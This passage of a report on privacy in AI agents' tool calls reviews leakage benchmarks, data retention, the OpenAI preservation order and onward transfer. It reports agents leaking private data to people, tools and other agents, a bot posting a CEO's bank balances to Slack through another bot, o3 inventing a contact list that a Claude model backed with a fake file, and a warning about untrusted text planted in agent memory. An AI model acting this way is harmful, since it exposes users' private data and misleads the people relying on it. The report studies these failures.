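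Changing one parameter can make a proper flow of information improper. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of medical data that a patient might share with a physician but wouldn't want a bank's loan officer to have. In the booking, the operation appears in both columns. The clinic needs to know about it for treatment, but the search company has no part in the user's care and could have done its job without knowing.

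None of the five parameters depends on whether the recipient is a person. The theory identifies recipients by their role, and the clinic's booking agent has much the same role as its receptionist. On this view, steps (c) and (e) belong together, and only the search query looks out of place. This nearly reverses the intuition that an email to a person deserves the closest check.

A reasonable objection is that the norms come from what people expect, and people may expect different things of software than of a receptionist, who will probably soon forget the details. The theory can account for this through the transmission principle, but someone still has to specify the norm, and there may not yet be a settled one for exchanges between agents.

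Even in familiar cases, people can disagree about which information should be protected. Guo and colleagues had a person review 157 items that their benchmark labelled as protected, and the reviewer agreed with 94.3% of the labels. The disagreements included a guest's personal preferences, which the reviewer thought hotel staff could reasonably have.

### What agents disclose to people

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) introduces AgentCIBench, a test based on contextual integrity. Each of its 117 scenarios has a task, a recipient, a set of personal apps filled with invented data, and lists of the items the agent must and must not share. In some scenarios, private items sit next to the relevant ones on the screen. Others use a vague instruction such as "summarise my list", or depend on the agent noticing who the recipient is.

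In a test of 15 agents, the agents disclosed at least one forbidden item in 67.9% of scenarios on average. Twelve of them did so in more than half. The rates ranged from 13.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 had a low rate of 18.8%, partly because it refused 41.9% of the tasks. It leaked in 32.4% of the tasks it attempted.

The main study gave the agents the contents of the apps as structured text. In a smaller study, two Claude models operated the apps through the screen. Opus 4.7 leaked information in 6 of the 14 runs in which it produced any output, and Sonnet 4.6 in 8 of 10. In one run, the user asked Opus to send a colleague named Nora the remaining items on a to-do list. Opus sent all 12 items, and the model judging the run counted four of them as leaks, including entries about a plumber and a vet. One can fairly object that the agent sent what the user had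 asked for, though most human assistants would probably have left out the vet entry.

Goel and Gurevych searched for scenarios that lead agents to overshare, so they advise using the leakage rates to rank agents, not to predict leakage in practice. The rankings suggest that an agent can be useful without oversharing. Opus 4.7 shared everything it was supposed to in 81.2% of scenarios and leaked in relatively few.

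AgentCIScope, a benchmark by Guo and colleagues, tests newer models that use MCP tools connected to simulated versions of services such as Gmail, Slack and Booking. It has 936 tasks and 12 agents, each combining one of eight models with one of four agent frameworks. The researchers counted a task as leaky if any protected item reached someone who shouldn't have it.

| Agent | Leaked in a single run | Leaked at least once in five runs |
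|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenClaw | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenClaw | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Agents SDK | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's ADK | 94.4% | 98.2% |

The same model leaked more in one framework than in another, so leakage doesn't depend on the model alone. The type of information mattered even more. On average, agents leaked 17.1% of the credit-card details they were supposed to protect, compared with 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. They seem to recognise information that looks secret but miss facts that are private only because of the context, such as most of the details in a physiotherapy booking.

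These rates are also higher than a user should expect from ordinary tasks, because the researchers tried every candidate task on another agent and kept only those that made it leak.

In both benchmarks, the forbidden recipients are people, such as Nora or the hiring manager. AgentCIScope's agents reach them by calling tools, so every leak goes out in a tool call, as the email in step (e) would. The researchers scored what reached the hiring manager, but not what the mail provider received on the way.

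### What agents disclose to tools and other agents

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) directly examines communication between agents. In its motivating case, which is similar to the physiotherapy example, a scheduling agent sent its user an appointment confirmation with no sensitive details, but sent the patient's complete medical record to a verification agent.

The researchers wrote 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario gives the agents 29 sensitive fields, of which the task needs three. The researchers ran the scenarios on five models and got 4,979 usable runs, which they used mostly to compare what reached the user with what passed between two agents in the same system. They measured tool inputs on a much smaller sample.

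| Channel | Who or what receives it | Runs with a leak | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final output | The user | 27.2% | 4,979 runs |
| Messages between agents | Another agent in the same system | 68.8% | 4,979 runs |
| Shared memory | Agents in the same system | 46.7% | 4,979 runs |
| Tool inputs | An outside service | 62% to 86%, depending on the model | 100 scenarios per model |

Messages between agents leaked more than final outputs for all five models. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leak rates were 28.1% for messages and 3.3% for final outputs, and for GPT-4o they were 76.8% and 17.2%.

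The tool-input figures are the most relevant to the knee-surgery search because those calls go to an outside service. They suggest the models often passed along far more than the tool needed. But this sample was small and seems unusual, since the leak rate for its final outputs was close to zero, compared with 27.2% in the full set.

The figure for messages between agents doesn't measure outbound communication as defined here, because both agents belong to one system and their messages resemble the main agent briefing its own helper. El Yagoubi and colleagues count these messages because they apply a strict rule that even trusted parts of a system should receive only what they need. It is hard to tell how strict the rule is, because they say in one place that the permitted fields vary by channel and in another treat all the sensitive fields as off limits for internal messages.

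In a separate test of four agent frameworks without attacks, messages between agents leaked in 28% to 35% of runs, compared with 68.8% in the full set. The paper attributes the difference to the attacks in the full set, but the full set's runs without attacks leaked at 69.3%. Something else about the two tests must differ, so 68.8% shouldn't be taken as typical of agents in general.

An exchange with the clinic's agent would also continue for several messages. Sharma and colleagues studied such exchanges using 4,410 pairings of a sender, a receiver and a social task. The sending agent had the memories of an invented person, with 147 personal attributes on average, and the receiving agent played a role such as a psychiatrist or a landlord. They ran the dialogues with open models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families, and compared one-turn and six-turn dialogues for three of the models.

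With no privacy instructions, the smallest Qwen model in that comparison leaked about three times as much over six turns as over one. A larger Qwen model leaked about the same amount over both, and a Llama model leaked 1.4 times as much over six. The rates appear on two scales that differ by a factor of ten, so the ratios are more reliable. For almost every model, leakage per turn peaked in the first turn or two and then fell, although the total kept growing. For step (c), this suggests that checking the agent's opening message would catch much of the leakage, but not all of it.

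Sharma and colleagues also found that models that shared more of the information a task required leaked more unnecessary information. They consider this a structural feature of current agents, but Opus 4.7's results on AgentCIBench make that hard to accept as a general rule. It may be true of the smaller open models they tested.

### Whether a human recipient would have made a difference

None of these five benchmarks changes only the recipient to test whether agents are more or less careful with machines than with people. Such a test would help someone decide whether a call to a machine should get the same check as an email.

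| Benchmark | Recipient | Human and machine compared? | Who judged the leaks | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCIBench (Goel and Gurevych) | People | No | Text matching and a model | Up to Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| AgentCIScope (Guo and colleagues) | People, reached through tools | No | A model | Up to Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra |
| AgentLeak (El Yagoubi and colleagues) | The user, another agent, outside tools | Partly, but much else differs | Text matching and a model | GPT-4o and others of its generation |
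| *Loose Lips* (Sharma and colleagues) | An agent playing a human role | No | Two models | Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 |
| TOP-Bench (Qiao and colleagues) | Whoever reads the final answer | No | Two models | Up to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash |

AgentLeak comes closest, and its results fit the idea that models take more care with what a person will read. El Yagoubi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's safety filters focus on what users see. But a message to a second agent also has a different purpose from a final output. An agent that delegates work has a reason to pass on background that a summary for the user can leave out, and it might give a human assistant just as much.

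*Loose Lips* can't separate the two kinds of recipient either. Its prompt tells the sending agent that it is in a simulated interaction between two agents and that the other agent is acting as someone such as a landlord. The transcript therefore can't show whether the sender treated the other agent as a landlord or as software.

All five studies use invented secrets. This makes the experiments ethical and easy to score, but the researchers decided what was private and where the agent would find it. All five also rely at least partly on models to detect leaks, because agents often paraphrase. The researchers' checks of this detection were mostly reassuring. The judge in AgentCIScope, for example, agreed with a human on 92% of 50 tasks. Errors of that size could matter when two agents have similar scores, but they can't explain a range from 32.5% to 94.4%.

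AgentCIScope shows that recent agents still disclose too much to people, but the figures for disclosure in tool inputs come from models that developers have since replaced several times. Newer models may disclose less in their search queries, but these benchmarks don't measure whether they do.

A direct test wouldn't be difficult to design. Researchers could give an agent the discharge letter and the booking task, keep the message field the same, and tell it in some runs that a receptionist will read the message and in others that booking software will. A third set of runs could replace the clinic with a search tool. AgentCIBench already has scenarios in which the agent has to adjust what it shares to the person it is addressing, so extending them to machines would be a fairly small change.

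## How long a call's contents last

The persistence of a call is how long its contents remain stored where the user cannot delete them. A call that takes a second can leave records that last for months or years, just as an email can sit in a receptionist's inbox for years. The speed of a call is therefore not a good reason to check it less carefully than an email.

### Where the contents stay

One call can leave several records, often with different companies.

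| Record | Who sets the retention period | Can the user see the period? | Can the user shorten it or delete the record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs on the tool's server | The server's operator | Sometimes, in a privacy policy | Only if the operator offers this or the law requires it |
| Data behind an MCP handle | The server's operator | Only if the tool's description or a policy states it | Only if the operator provides a way |
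| A2A task and its history | The operator of the remote agent | A2A has no standard way to show it | A2A has no method for deleting a task |
| The remote agent's memory | The same operator | Rarely | Only by asking the operator |
| Backups | Whoever runs the system | Rarely | Usually not; they expire on a schedule |
| Training data | The company that trains the model | Often, in its terms | Often by refusing in advance, but not once training is over |
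| Logs at the agent's model provider | The provider, with some options for the agent's developer | Yes, in published terms | The developer can, in part |

Operators keep logs to find faults, bill customers and catch abuse. A standard web-server log records the time, the network address and the page requested. It normally leaves out the body of the request, where an MCP client puts the arguments. But the search company's software has to read the query "physiotherapist after knee surgery 3056" to answer it, and could easily log it separately. An MCP server can also mark an argument for clients to copy into a request header, where the machines that route the request can read it. Model Context Protocol advises developers not to do this with passwords or personal information.

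An MCP tool's definition has no field for how long the server keeps what it receives, so the client has no standard way to check this before it sends the query. The user would have to find the search company's privacy policy, assuming they know which company it is.

### Baskets that outlive the connection

The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is "stateless", which means that it no longer has sessions and nothing in the protocol links one call to the next. This doesn't limit what servers can store. A server that needs to remember something between calls now stores it and gives the agent a handle, a short string that identifies the stored data.

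The specification's example is a shopping basket. The agent calls create_basket, and the server returns an identifier, bsk_a1b2c3. When the agent adds an item, it includes that identifier so the server can find and update the basket. The server keeps the basket after the connection closes. The Model Context Protocol recommends, but does not require, that servers state how long they keep such data in the description of the tool that creates it, for example "baskets expire after 24 hours of inactivity", so that the model can take this into account.

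Suppose the clinic's server works the same way. The agent starts a draft booking, adds the operation and the user's preferred times over three calls, then finds a cheaper clinic and stops. Under MCP, the first clinic gets no signal that the user has gone. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that servers can no longer rely on a session timeout or automatic clean-up when a client disconnects, so each developer has to plan for abandoned data. If the clinic's developer forgot to, the draft could stay in the database indefinitely. Even a stated expiry time might apply only to the handle, leaving the data in place.

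If a server doesn't require a login, anyone who has the handle can open the draft. The specification recommends making such handles hard to guess and limiting their lifetime. The release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) presents the model's ability to pass handles between tools as an advantage, but it also means that a handle that opens the draft could end up in another company's logs.

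### Stored tasks and the other agent's memory

The discussion in step (c) can leave a fuller record than the search. If the clinic's agent opens a task, the server stores the results as artifacts and the messages as history, according to Google Cloud. The history would include the user's answer about which knee and, if the agent attached it, the discharge letter.

The user's agent can read this record back but has no standard way to erase it. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* lists methods for fetching, cancelling and subscribing to tasks, but none for deleting them, and its only methods for individual messages are for sending them. Cancelling a task stops the work but doesn't necessarily remove anything. In Vectara's *A2A Protocol*, which documents one company's version, the server responds to a cancellation by returning the task's new state.

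When an agent fetches a task in A2A, it can specify a history length, which Google Cloud's *Method* defines as the number of recent messages to retrieve. This setting limits what the server returns but doesn't affect what it stores, so it is not a privacy control. According to AG2, a framework for building agents, some servers return the full history regardless of this number.

The clinic's agent may keep a second record for its own use. Pydantic's *fasta2a*, the documentation of a library for building A2A servers, describes two stores. One holds tasks, including their messages, in A2A's format, and the other holds the conversation's context in whatever format suits the agent. The user's agent can request the tasks through A2A but not the stored context, because the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* treats each agent's internals as private. The clinic could therefore clear the task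 and still leave a note in its agent's memory that this patient had knee surgery and prefers mornings.

A call's contents are even harder to delete once they are in a backup or have been used to train a model. Removing one record from an old backup is difficult, so companies often wait for the whole backup to expire. Deleting the original text doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. The user's best chance to keep the text out of training is before the call, through a setting or a choice of provider.

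### What two model providers promise

The model provider receives the agent's working conversation in every round, so its terms apply to all five steps of the booking. OpenAI sets out its terms for developers in some detail, and Anthropic does the same in *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and *API and data retention*.

| | OpenAI's API | Anthropic's API |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Logs for abuse monitoring last up to 30 days; the Responses API also stores responses for at least 30 days | Anthropic deletes inputs and outputs within 30 days |
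| Kept until the customer deletes it | Conversations, and files without an expiry date | Transcripts from its hosted agents, and files without an expiry date |
| Kept longer | When the law requires it, or to protect OpenAI's services or other people from harm | Up to 2 years for flagged inputs and outputs, up to 7 years for their safety scores and 5 years for feedback |
| Used for training | Only if the customer opts in | Only with express permission |
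| Zero retention | For approved customers, on eligible endpoints | For customers with an agreement, on eligible features |

The customer in this table is the developer who built the agent. The developer chooses the features and decides whether to apply for zero retention, and the user may never find out about these choices. People who use Claude directly have different terms. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says that deleted chats leave its back-end systems within 30 days. In an October 2025 version of the same policy, Anthropic gave a retention period of up to five years for chats that users allowed it to use to improve its models.

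Zero retention has several exceptions. OpenAI features that need to store data, such as Conversations, still do so. OpenAI also keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and it can withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models after giving written notice. Anthropic's version excludes the MCP connector, which lets Claude call remote MCP servers through Anthropic's API. The API doesn't block the connector for zero-retention customers, so a developer could add it and lose the protection for that data without seeing an error.

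Anthropic is stricter about its newest models. It requires 30 days of retention unless it authorises an exception, and its API rejects requests from customers whose settings don't allow this. AWS does the same on Amazon Bedrock, its service for running various companies' models. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that Anthropic partly relaxed the requirement after customers complained. Anthropic plans to move the stored data to cloud storage that the customer controls, and until that is available, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with zero retention.

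The most important exception for the knee-surgery search is that zero retention covers only the provider's own systems. OpenAI notes that MCP servers keep data under their own policies. Anthropic gives a similar warning about third-party tools and about websites, which may keep the URLs an agent fetches. The search company could therefore keep the query in its logs for years even if the model provider keeps nothing.

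### The 2025 preservation order

A court can also override a provider's stated deletion period. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted its logs as evidence. In January 2025, magistrate judge Ona T. Wang denied their request for "wholesale preservation" but asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI did not commit to either. On May 13, Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025).

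The order affected users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, along with API customers without a zero-retention agreement, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). OpenAI would normally have removed their deleted chats and API content within 30 days. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu customers, or API customers with zero retention, whose content OpenAI had not stored.

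An agent's tool calls are part of its model's output. If an agent had used OpenAI's API to write the knee-surgery query that June, without zero data retention, the query would presumably have been among the logs that OpenAI had to keep. The search company's policy, however strict, would not have affected that copy.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on September 26, 2025, after about four and a half months, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on October 9. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also had to continue preserving logs from accounts linked to web domains the publishers had listed. On October 22, OpenAI said it would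 continue to store the historical data from April to September 2025, with access limited to a small legal and security team, but it gave no end date. A chat that someone in California deleted in June 2025 may therefore still be in OpenAI's storage.

In January 2026 a district judge upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms*, 2026). In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for, among other things, deleting logs (Moreno, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, 2026). OpenAI replied in August that it had not violated a preservation order (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026). A user is unlikely to be able to check what OpenAI kept, since even the publishers' lawyers have to go to court to find out.

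OpenAI's current terms allow longer retention when the law requires it, so a similar order today would not contradict them. But a user who relied on a 30-day limit would get much less protection than they expected. Zero retention protected customers better during the order because OpenAI had nothing to preserve.

### Compared with an email

The email in step (e) also leaves copies. The user has one in the sent folder, the user's and clinic's email providers may have others, and the clinic's computers and backups may hold more. The user can delete only their own. Some mail programs offer an "undo send" button, but it typically works by holding the message for a few seconds before sending it, and can't recall it after that.

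The receptionist may forget the details by the following week, but anyone with access to the inbox can still find the email. The clinic may also copy the details into the patient's file, which in many countries it has to keep for years. It would probably do the same with what its booking agent learned in step (c), so it may hold the information for about as long through either channel. The booking agent's supplier may also keep a copy, as may the clinic's mail company.

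A person can misread an email but can also understand a correction. Suppose the agent names the wrong knee. In (e), the user can send "Sorry, it's the right knee", and the receptionist will probably ignore the first version, even though both emails remain. In (c), the user's agent can send a correction while the task is open, and the booking agent may handle it just as well. But the booking agent might act on the first message within a second, before anyone notices the mistake, whereas a receptionist may not open the email for an hour.

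The search in (b) is the hardest of the three to correct. If the patient is the user's mother, the search company may wrongly infer that the user had the operation, and a search tool normally provides no way to correct this. A second query, "physiotherapist for my mother", would only add another record. A receptionist or a booking agent might ask who the patient is, but the search company is unlikely to.

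The user may also lack a copy of the query. An email normally appears in the sent folder, but a tool call appears only in the host's records, which the host may not keep or show to the user. Without a copy, the user wouldn't know what to ask the search company to delete. If the query went out under the agent developer's shared account, the company may also be unable to tell which queries were the user's, which would make deletion harder.

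The email may still last longer than the query, because a search company could delete its logs after a week while a clinic might never empty its inbox. How long each message lasts depends on the receiving organisation's habits, and the user can't infer it from whether a person or a program receives the message.

### Two kinds of irreversibility

People call an action irreversible when they can't delete the record of it, and also when they can't undo its effect. Deleting the only copy of the discharge letter can't be undone, but it leaves no record with any outside company. If the user cancels a booking in time and without a fee, the appointment is gone, but the clinic's system may show it for years.

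| Action | Can the user delete the outside record? | Can the user undo the effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the search query in (b) | Only if the search company allows it | There may be nothing to undo, unless someone has used the information |
| Telling the booking agent about the operation in (c) | A2A has no way to do it; the user would have to ask the clinic | Not if the clinic has acted on it |
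| Calling confirm_booking in (d), then cancelling in time | Probably not | Yes |
| Calling confirm_booking in (d), then cancelling late | Probably not | No, the $60 fee applies |
| Emailing the receptionist in (e) | Only if the clinic agrees | Not once the receptionist has read it |
| Deleting the only copy of the discharge letter | There is no outside record | No |

When an agent's query discloses information, deleting the log before anyone reads it prevents most of the harm the query could do. Deletion comes too late once someone has used the query to identify a patient or set a price. A short retention period leaves less time for that to happen, but it doesn't stop a recipient who uses the information immediately.

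Rules for agents usually refer to effects, as in the Model Spec's warning about side effects. Under the proposed MCP label reversibleHint, a search tool could plausibly qualify as reversible, since a search doesn't book or delete anything. The client would then receive a label marking the call as safe to reverse, even though the search company still held the user's surgery and postcode.

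## Who ends up receiving the contents

The reach of a call is the set of people and systems that eventually receive its contents. An agent addresses each call to one server, but the company that runs the server may pass the contents to other companies, and some servers exist to show those contents to other people. A user who approves a call usually sees only the address of the first server.

### How a call travels onward

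Suppose that in step (c) the user's agent tells the clinic's booking agent that the patient has had a ligament reconstruction and prefers mornings. An ordinary clinic might handle the message like this:

1. The company that supplies the booking agent receives the message on its servers.
2. That company sends the conversation to the developer of the language model behind the agent.
3. The booking agent asks an insurer's agent whether the patient's policy covers the session.
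4. The clinic's diary software sends a name, a time and a phone number to a company that texts reminders.

Five organisations, including the clinic, now hold some of what the user's agent wrote, though not all the same part. The user's agent receives only an offer of Tuesday at 10:15. The texting company learns about the appointment but not about the knee, unless the reminder mentioned it. The user can't easily find out which company received what, because neither A2A nor MCP shows what happens behind the first server.

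People also pass on information they receive. A receptionist who got the email in step (e) might phone the insurer and enter the appointment in the diary. But the receptionist would probably tell the insurer only what it needed to know, whereas software can easily forward the whole message.

One such chain formed in March 2025, when an X user asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to suggest a name for a crypto token. According to The Block's *Bankr bot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree*, Grok suggested "DebtReliefBot" in a public reply, and Bankr, a bot run by other developers, created the token. techAU's *XAI is on track to earn $1M without even trying* reports that a request posted on X goes through an API to Bankr's servers, which call the API of Privy, a digital wallet provider. Bankr then used another automated service, Clanker, to issue the token on a public blockchain.

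Grok wrote a short reply on one website, and the reply triggered Privy and Clanker without anyone at xAI having to choose them. Bankr's developers eventually stopped this by making their bot ignore Grok, after the two had produced 17 tokens. The case shows how far a message can travel, but it doesn't show any harm to privacy, because the reply was public from the start and contained nothing private.

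### Calls that publish

Other calls have a wide reach as soon as the first server accepts them. Suppose the agent searches an open-source clinic directory whose developers discuss faults on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The search returns nothing, and the agent helpfully reports the bug. Leaving out the login details, its request might be:

```http
POST /repos/example/clinic-finder/issues/42/comments

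{ "body": "No results for: physiotherapist after knee surgery 3056" }
```

Posting a comment in a public GitHub discussion is an API call much like the timetable lookup, but it also publishes a statement under the account owner's name. Anyone can read the comment, and search engines can index the page. GitHub also emails it to people who follow the discussion, and deleting the comment later does not remove those emails.

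In a private repository, an identical request would reach only the project's members. The repository's visibility is a GitHub setting that doesn't appear in the request, and the owner can later make the repository public, exposing old comments along with new ones. A gate that examined only the type of call and its text couldn't determine who would read it. Neither MCP's nor OpenAI's version of the openWorldHint label helps much, because neither distinguishes publishing from other kinds of external interaction.

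People already let AI agents open pull requests while they are away from their desks, according to a description quoted in Krebs on Security (2026). A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, with a written explanation, and on a public project anyone can read both.

An API call can also publish content that the person behind it expects to stay private. In 2025, Grok's share button created a page with a unique link that users could send in a private message, but search engines could also index the page. *Maskın "Grok" çat-botu yüz minlərlə istifadəçi söhbətini internetə sızdırıb*, the Azerbaijani news agency Report's summary of a Forbes investigation, put the number of exposed chats at more than 370,000. Some contained names, medical questions or passwords. People pressed that button themselves, but an agent with a tool for creating share links could make the same mistake, and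 the server's reply would contain only a link, with no warning that search engines could index the page.

### The Gradient Institute's three settings

Whether a sender can influence onward transfer depends largely on who controls the other agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sorts deployments on this basis. Researchers at the Gradient Institute wrote the report in August for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which funded it but does not necessarily endorse its conclusions.

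They use the word "link" for any channel through which one agent affects another. It can be a structured API call, a message in ordinary language or a file that both agents open. The choice of channel changes the engineering, but the variable they consider central is which organisational boundary the link crosses. They distinguish three settings by the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common:

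| Setting | Who makes the rules | What trust rests on | Who can apply controls | A possible case in the booking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation, for every agent | Knowing where each agent came from | That organisation | The main agent and its price-comparison helper |
| Federated governance | Several organisations, under an agreed framework | The framework, or whoever runs it | Each organisation for its own agents, and the framework | A booking platform that the clinic and the agent's developer have both joined |
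| Open environment | Nobody centrally, though participants may adopt shared standards | Verification, if there is any | Each organisation for its own agents, and collective action | A clinic's agent that the user's agent found online |

A company can misjudge which row it is in. Reid and colleagues warn that a system built to serve human customers may start dealing with customers' agents, which the company doesn't govern. For example, a clinic that designed its booking assistant for patients could end up in the third row without deciding to.

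Their analysis of leaks between agents defines context leakage as one party's data turning up in another party's context, and gives two conditions that make it more likely. Developers mostly train language models to talk with a single user, so the models are poor at tracking who may know what. Agents also often hand work to each other in free text, and the receiving agent can't tell what the sender meant to include from what it should have removed. If the user's agent mentions a medication to the clinic's agent, nothing in the text marks it as something to leave out of the query to the insurer.

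Current practice may make this worse. Reid and colleagues consulted people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that when one customer-service agent hands a query to another, it typically passes on the original context in full. They point out that this leaves little room for misunderstanding. It also gives every later agent in the chain everything the first one had. A handoff with fixed fields would be better for both clarity and privacy. A form with spaces for "service", "date range" and "first visit" gives the next agent what it needs and has no place for a discharge letter, though adding a free-text "notes" field would create one.

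For a single organisation, they list several other controls against context leakage:

- giving each agent only the information it may pass on;
- having agents work with placeholders, which a trusted program replaces with real data only after checking that the agent may output it;
- having an agent write a script to process the data, and running the script in software that tracks where each item came from and blocks unauthorised destinations;
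- inspecting text before it leaves the system.

These measures all act on the sender's side, so a sender should still be able to use them when the recipient belongs to someone else, but they don't control what happens after the message arrives. A placeholder can keep the patient's name from a helper agent, but the clinic needs the real name, and the user's software can't control where the name goes once the clinic has it. Reading the recipient's logs, checking what its agent has stored and shutting down agents it has started all require access to the recipient's system. In a federated setting, the agreement could require the clinic to do these things or to limit onward transfer, but in an open setting the user would have to rely on whatever the clinic had chosen to do.

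The report is a framework for thinking about risk. It doesn't measure how often information passes from one organisation's agents to another's. It also doesn't recommend particular controls, because the right ones depend on what could go wrong in each deployment.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, appeared in late January 2026. It resembles Reddit, with forums on subjects such as consciousness and cryptocurrency. Many of its members ran on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that can read its user's calendar and clear their inbox. According to Gazetteer SF's *Manic Monday*, humans cannot post on Moltbook but can read the forums.

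The posts are messages that agents send to a server for other agents to read, but they appear on a public website. Exempting exchanges between machines from review, on the grounds that no person is involved, would therefore exempt these public posts. This matters in practice because of what the agents post about. Fortune (2026) described agents discussing how to automate Android phones and one agent complaining about its human.

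Other agents that read a post receive its contents too. Fortune quoted a security warning that agents can write fragments of untrusted text into their long-term memory, where the fragments may later combine into instructions. The warning concerned attacks, but an agent could store a fact about another agent's user in the same way, and deleting the post wouldn't remove it from that agent's memory.

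People disagreed from the start about who was really writing the posts on Moltbook. The site's bots had apparently written its code and launched it as well as posting on it, and some observers took this as a sign that AI was escaping human control. Gazetteer SF reported that sceptics asked how anyone could rule out a group of people prompting the agents to look autonomous. One comment in Fortune was that Moltbook created a "shared fictional context" for the agents, in which coordinated storylines would produce odd results.

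These doubts matter a lot for some claims about Moltbook. If a person told an agent to complain about its owner, or the agent was playing a role, the complaint is poor evidence that agents disclose real facts on their own initiative. But a true detail about a user's operation would be equally public whether the agent volunteered it or a person prompted it.

### Bank balances in a company Slack channel

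The second case involves real information. Shane Mac is the chief executive of XMTP Labs. Base's *Why agents?* describes developers using the company's messaging technology for agents. Mac therefore has a commercial interest in how agents communicate, although the story is hardly flattering to him.

Mac used Grok Bot, a personal agent from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Mint's *Personal AI agents are great*, a Wall Street Journal interview, explains that he had set up two bots. "Personal CFO" had read-only access to his bank accounts, and "Chief of Staff" was connected to his company's Slack. An employee then alerted him to a message in a team channel that showed his checking and savings balances, the costs of a house project and his recurring payments for Netflix and car insurance.

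The published accounts differ on how it got there:

| Question | Accounts |
|---|---|
| What went wrong? | Mint: the agent confused chat groups with similar names and, in Mac's words, "handled an ambiguous instruction badly". Heute's *KI postet Finanzen von CEO in Firmen-Slack*: the finance bot had no access to Slack, but it could communicate with the bot that did, which took the title "CFO" as a reason to post in the executives' channel |
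| Did anyone ask for the post? | Heute, quoting Mac on X: nobody had prompted it |
| Who could read it? | Heute: other executives, for about two hours. t3n's *Kontostand und Ausgaben gepostet* (2026): the channel was public, so others at the company could see it |

Some of these accounts can be reconciled. Mac may have given an instruction about his monthly summary that was vague enough for the bot to misapply, without ever asking for a post in Slack. But Mint and Heute both depend on Mac's description, which draws on the bot's explanation of its own behavior. That explanation is weak evidence because a language model can write a plausible reason without any record of the cause. Mac told the Journal that the Grok Bot team had reported fixing the problem.

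A third explanation, from Ancell (2026) in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, is that the leak happened because the agents shared one cloud computer. Copes, in *A deep dive into Grok Bot*, confirms that all of a user's bots share one computer, including its files, browser cookies and logged-in sessions, and concludes that a second bot is not a security boundary. Any bot can also openly hand off work to another when the user is in the app, according to *Work with Grok Bot*, Cursor's documentation for the product.

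Mac had reasonably assumed that a bot without a Slack connection couldn't post to Slack. If Heute's account is right, the finance bot only needed to reach a bot that could. Security engineers call a similar pattern a confused deputy, in which an agent without permission for an action gets an agent with permission to do it. Reid and colleagues advise checking permission again at every sensitive action, instead of treating another agent's request as proof that the user agreed. Here, the check would have needed to run just before the post and compare the contents with the channel.

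Checking messages between the two bots might not have been enough, because agents that share files can pass information without messaging each other. Reid and colleagues describe an example from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work together. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked a Claude model to look it up. The Claude model created an empty file with a suitable name, and other agents that found the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list.

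The read-only setting on Mac's bank accounts apparently worked as intended, since no money moved. Like MCP's read-only label, it limited what the agent could change at the bank but not where the balances went next. Clubic's *Grok s’invite dans vos comptes bancaires pour gérer vos finances* reported that Elon Musk had promised to refund users for Grok Bot's mistakes. Rasa Jurgutytė, a security researcher at Cybernews, had objected in August that Musk could repay lost money but couldn't undo a disclosure.

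The disagreement over the channel matters because a Slack post can reach more than the people who read it there. Slack says its assistant, Slackbot, draws on all the public information in a workspace, along with any private information that the person asking can already see. Slackbot could therefore have given Mac's balances to a colleague who had never opened the channel if it was public, but only to executives if it was restricted to them. According to Slack's account of its June update, a new message can also prompt Slackbot to act without anyone asking it to. Entrepreneur's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff Uses AI to Monitor Employee Conversations* notes that workspace owners and administrators can sometimes read private messages too. None of the accounts of Mac's case reports that his balances spread in these ways, but a post to "the team" could have spread them without anyone forwarding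 it.

### Calls to one known service

These cases are arguably unusual. Most calls go to one known service, under a contract the agent's developer has accepted, and the contents stay there.

Reid and colleagues found in their consultations that companies rarely build systems of connected agents on purpose. Customer-facing agents mostly have narrow jobs, and often only one is active at a time. The timetable lookup in step (a) probably reaches only the transit authority and whoever hosts its server, and it wouldn't matter much if it went further. A contract that restricts what the provider may do with the data reduces the risk further.

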